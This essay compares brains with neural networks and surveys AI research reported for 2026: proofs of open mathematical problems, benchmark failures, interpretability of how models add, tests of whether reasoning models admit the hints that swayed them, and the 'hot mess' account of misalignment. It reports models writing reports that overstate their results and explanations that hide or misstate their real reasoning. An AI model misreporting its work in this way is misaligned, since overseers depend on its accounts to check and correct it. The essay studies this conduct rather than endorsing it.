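The brain has many other features that today's networks lack. An artificial neuron multiplies each incoming number by the strength of its connection, adds up the results and passes on a number. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) contrasts this with a neuron in a maggot, which has 130 inputs and 200 outputs and only signals how far the maggot's body has stretched. Brains also use slow chemical signals and keep learning, while developers usually fix a language model's connections before releasing it. Backpropagation, the standard method for training deep networks, did not come directly from neuroscience.

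Artificial networks and brains also have similarities. Networks that recognise pictures detect edges first, then larger shapes, then things like ears and faces. The neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found a similar progression in the visual system of cats, and engineers borrowed the idea. The similarities are more interesting in language models, because nobody designed them to resemble the parts of the brain that handle language. Ev Fedorenko's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has found that these models and brains can process sentences in similar ways. This fits Marr's distinction between problems, procedures and hardware, since two systems with the same problem may end up with related procedures even if their parts are very different.

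The neuroscientist Srikanth Ramaswamy told Quanta that artificial networks have "no way to reason" like a human brain. He is probably right if he means that they reason by a different process, but their mathematical work in 2026 shows that they can do work that requires reasoning.

### What AI could do by the end of 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. Live Science reported that month, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. (An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as other software.) The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes how much of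 the credit belongs to OpenAI. In November, Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that this can happen with no outside force.

People also used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis that month. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) how, within days of the Buckmaster and Alpöge proof, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written answer to a question about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s.

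Landgrebe and Smith's complaints about benchmarks don't apply to results like these, because a model can't have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody had solved, and a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. The results are also awkward for Lucas and Penrose, who chose mathematics as the place where human minds most clearly go beyond programs. Their argument from Gödel was about what machines could do in principle, so these results can't refute it, but anyone who took it as a reason to expect machines to be bad at mathematics was wrong.

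The same kinds of systems still make mistakes that most people would not. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (November 2026) collected 544 questions that people find easy, built from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best of the 18 models they tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Occasional independent slips would be enough to explain a fall of that size, since a student who has a 97% chance of getting a question right each time will get it right five times in a row only 86% of the time. Such slips would still matter in a job where one in fifty is too many.

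Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. Brains evolved to see long before anybody could prove a theorem, so a system that can do research mathematics but misreads a simple picture has acquired its abilities in a very different order. We should expect roughly this if machines that learn mainly from text are worst at what people don't learn by reading. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) blame the limits of chatbots on their lack of a body and apparent lack of awareness. The test results fit the explanation about the body fairly well. But Pothos and Widdows also count embodiment and self-awareness among the essentials for humanity's greatest achievements, such as complex scientific theories, and the new proofs make that harder to believe, at least for mathematics.

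Open-ended research is another weakness. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed. The models had not seen the human method, and Epoch AI spent thousands of dollars on their experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the human method, so it is hard to say how much they improved.

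Ashby argued that a search needs some signal of partial success, and AI seems to have advanced fastest where a machine can provide one cheaply. A mathematician can check a proof by machine within minutes, but testing a new training method takes expensive experiments, and somebody has to judge whether a small gain is real or a fluke.

### When models explain themselves

The overstated reports show that a model's account of its own work can be wrong. Researchers who study these accounts have an advantage over Nisbett and Wilson because they can see every number inside a model as it works, even if they don't understand most of them.

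Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how a small Claude model adds 36 and 59. One path through the network approximated the answer while another computed its last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude described carrying the 1, as people learn to do at school. The researchers suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, but had to find its own way to add.

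Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found an even stranger method in three mid-sized models, one unlike the addition children learn at school. These models represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a spring, and appear to add by rotating one number's position by the amount of the other. The rotation is like moving around a dial marked from 0 to 9. Nine marks on from 6 is 5, just past 0, and 5 is the last digit of 36 plus 59.

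An odd method does no harm if it gives the right answer, but some of Claude's explanations of its methods are more worrying. When Anthropic's researchers asked it for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described a calculation they could find no trace of inside the model. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led to the hint. But when it explained how it got the square root of 0.64, they could see it working out the square root of 64 as an intermediate step. Their method captures only a fraction of what happens inside the model, so a calculation they couldn't find might still have taken place.

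Other researchers have tested explanations on a larger scale. They use reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, and add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably changed its answer, and the researchers check whether its written reasoning acknowledges this. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

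Chua and Evans (2025) ran a similar test in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* and got a higher figure for DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged the hint 59% of the time. DeepSeek's ordinary model, which does not write out long reasoning before answering, did so only 7% of the time. This suggests that reasoning models describe their own reasoning more accurately than earlier models did, though still not reliably.

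*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a larger follow-up, tested 12 reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint in these cases ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 13 points apart.

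Young also searched for words that acknowledged the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young thinks the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A more mundane explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the working. Either way, the models differ from Maier's volunteers, who credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped them. The models' working usually included the true influence, even when their final answers did not.

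Models can also produce fluent but useless self-criticism. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on judging a writer's age, then told them the truth and asked them to explain their reasoning. A model blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. The model that wrote most fluently about its own stereotyping also showed the most stereotyping in its judgements.

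*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) compares models' explanations of their own reasoning with those of Nisbett and Wilson's subjects and split-brain patients, while warning readers not to assume that models think like people. The comparison is useful because a model's explanations can be wrong without any evolved need to persuade others. Claude learned to do sums and to explain them from different kinds of practice, which was enough to make its explanations differ from how it does the sums. People may confabulate for a similarly mundane reason, in which case confabulation is poor evidence that reasoning evolved to persuade.

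Models are an imperfect test of that theory, though. They learned to explain themselves from text by people who were often trying to persuade somebody, and developers then trained them further on ratings of their answers. Chua and Evans report some evidence that this kind of training makes models less open about what influenced them.

AI models usually answer hard questions better when they reason before answering, and this is a large part of why developers built reasoning models. The bolder claim, that reasoning does little except justify choices already made, is therefore false for these models. If it were true, more reasoning would not improve their answers.

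Since models can misreport their reasons, one alternative is to read their internal activity. In 2026 Anthropic introduced a method that uses two copies of a model. One copy describes a snapshot of the model's activity in a few English phrases, and the other tries to rebuild the snapshot from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilt snapshot more accurate. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can identify something without being true of it. For example, a postman can find the right house from "the one where the doctor lives" even if the person who lives there is a dentist.

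Šekrst and Geld prefer tests in which researchers change a system's internal activity and observe how its output changes. When Anthropic asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, researchers found activity that seemed to represent Texas. They replaced it with activity for California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Experimenters have not been able to use this method to check the reasons shoppers give for choosing a pair of stockings.

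### Whether the models have aims

Anthropic's researchers also found something in Claude that looks like a small aim. They asked it to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Activity for "rabbit" appeared before Claude began the second line, and Claude then wrote a line that led up to that word. The researchers had expected to show that it wrote word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end. When they removed the activity for "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

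Claude aimed for "rabbit" even though nobody gave it that goal and basic training only rewards a model for predicting the next word. This fits the aimless view's claim that purposes come from training and surroundings, but it also shows that a network can have a target of its own, at least while writing a line of verse.

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, noticed that people are very intelligent but have many conflicting goals, and suspected that greater intelligence comes with less coherence. To test this, he recruited 14 people he knew who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed AI models, animals and other organisms, famous people, and institutions, 60 in all. Five ranked the whole list by intelligence. Six others ranked it by coherence, meaning how well one fixed set of goals could explain each one's behavior. Nobody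 did both rankings or knew the hypothesis.

Among living things, organisations and AI models, those ranked as more intelligent were also ranked as less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein calls the result suggestive and gives good reasons for doubt. The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed greatly about coherence, so they may have been judging different qualities when they ranked it. A crow might also seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because people understand less of what crows do. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* makes the more practical objection that safety depends on how much influence a system has on the world, and that an incoherent system can have a lot.

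Three years later, Sohl-Dickstein and others replaced opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and divided their errors into two parts. *Bias* is how far the average answer is from the right one. *Variance* is how much the answers differ from one another. For numerical answers,

average squared error = bias² + variance

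and *incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10 and three models each try four times:

| Answers | Average squared error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 13, 13, 13 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 7, 13, 7, 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 100% |
| 10, 10, 10, 12 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 75% |

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of several sizes on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. By the end of 2026, the best models were well ahead of all of these. The clearest result was that incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning, or with the number of actions in a programming task. Long reasoning is partly a sign of a hard question, so the researchers also split attempts at the same question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer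 half was more incoherent but about as accurate.

That doesn't prove longer reasoning makes a model erratic. When the researchers allowed models to reason for longer, most became slightly less incoherent. Perhaps a model produces a very long answer when its reasoning has already gone wrong.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on every group of questions. Their incoherence fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though the researchers call the rise noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate each step of a program that moves toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks got bigger, their ability to aim for the right point improved faster than their ability to move toward it steadily.

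From this, Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of advanced AI will often look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical post, replies that their measure has little to do with what people usually mean by incoherence. By that measure, a rock counts as perfectly coherent, as does a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer. A nearly perfect model, like the third one in the table, can count as very incoherent. The post adds that incoherence fell with size in Google's Gemma 3 models on four of five groups of questions. In the discussion of the post, one of the researchers behind the paper agreed with some of these points, including that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligent AI, and suggested a narrower name for what they had measured.

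The critics have the stronger argument, and it also bears on whether the experiments support the aimless view. If nearly all of a model's error is variance, its answers are scattered around the right one. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several of o4-mini's attempts reduces the scatter, as expected from theory. We would have no reason to expect an aimless system's answers to center on the right one. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow made much the same argument about patients with cerebellar damage, whose hands swing about as they lift a glass of water to the mouth.

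These experiments used questions with known right answers, so they can't show whether a model has lasting goals that its developers didn't intend. The 10,000 agents that found the Navier–Stokes proof would not have done so without a stable aim, so models can at least stick to a goal that somebody gives them. On the whole, today's models support a mild version of the aimless view. The network starts with random connections and no purpose, and training turns it into something that can pursue a purpose, though often unsteadily.

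Today's AI systems also bear on how many procedures a builder has to find. Developers wrote a few general learning rules rather than separate programs for French, chess and algebra. Training then produced a great many special procedures, including methods of addition that no developer had thought of. This strongly supports the hope that a few rules and a lot of experience can be enough, though it doesn't prove that brains learn the same way.

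### Machines that learned from people

In 1951 the brain was the only thing Turing could point to that did original mathematics. Now a computer does it too, so nobody has to argue that neurons are like transistors, or that a program could imitate a brain, to show that a digital computer can prove an important new theorem. These computers also run on resources that people evidently can obtain, so even the strongest conclusion that people used to draw from the brain is settled for this kind of work. It isn't settled for intellectual work as a whole, because no system has yet matched people across all of it, as the results from Epoch AI and from Kelly and colleagues show.

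Today's language models still depend on human brains, which produced the text they are trained on. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) describes human writing as a filtered projection of brain activity, and proposes training models on brain scans as well, in the hope of recovering what the filter removes. Donoso works for a neurotechnology company, and the paper offers a theory without testing it, but its description of text is fair. When a model learns to continue a proof, it learns from the choices of people who knew which steps were worth trying, and it never has to discover counting, writing or the idea of a proof for itself.

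Because language models learn from human writing, they are weak evidence about how hard it is to find intelligence from nothing, which was the question that evolution raised. Even if human intelligence was a fluke, developers would still have had human writing to train them on, so the models' success would look the same whether such intelligence arises on one planet in ten or one in a billion.

The models can do more than repeat what people wrote. A new proof of an open problem is not in the text they were trained on, however much it draws on that text. People also depend on earlier work. Pothos and Widdows attribute humanity's achievements largely to communities of knowledge that written language made possible, and Andrew Wiles did not have to invent algebra before working on Fermat's Last Theorem.

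Some programs have needed no human examples. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, given only the rules of chess and Go, learned each game by playing against itself and beat the strongest programs of the time. But people had supplied the games, and the rules determine exactly who has won. People had no such rules when they developed language, farming and mathematics, and no group of machines has yet developed comparable knowledge without learning from what humans already knew.
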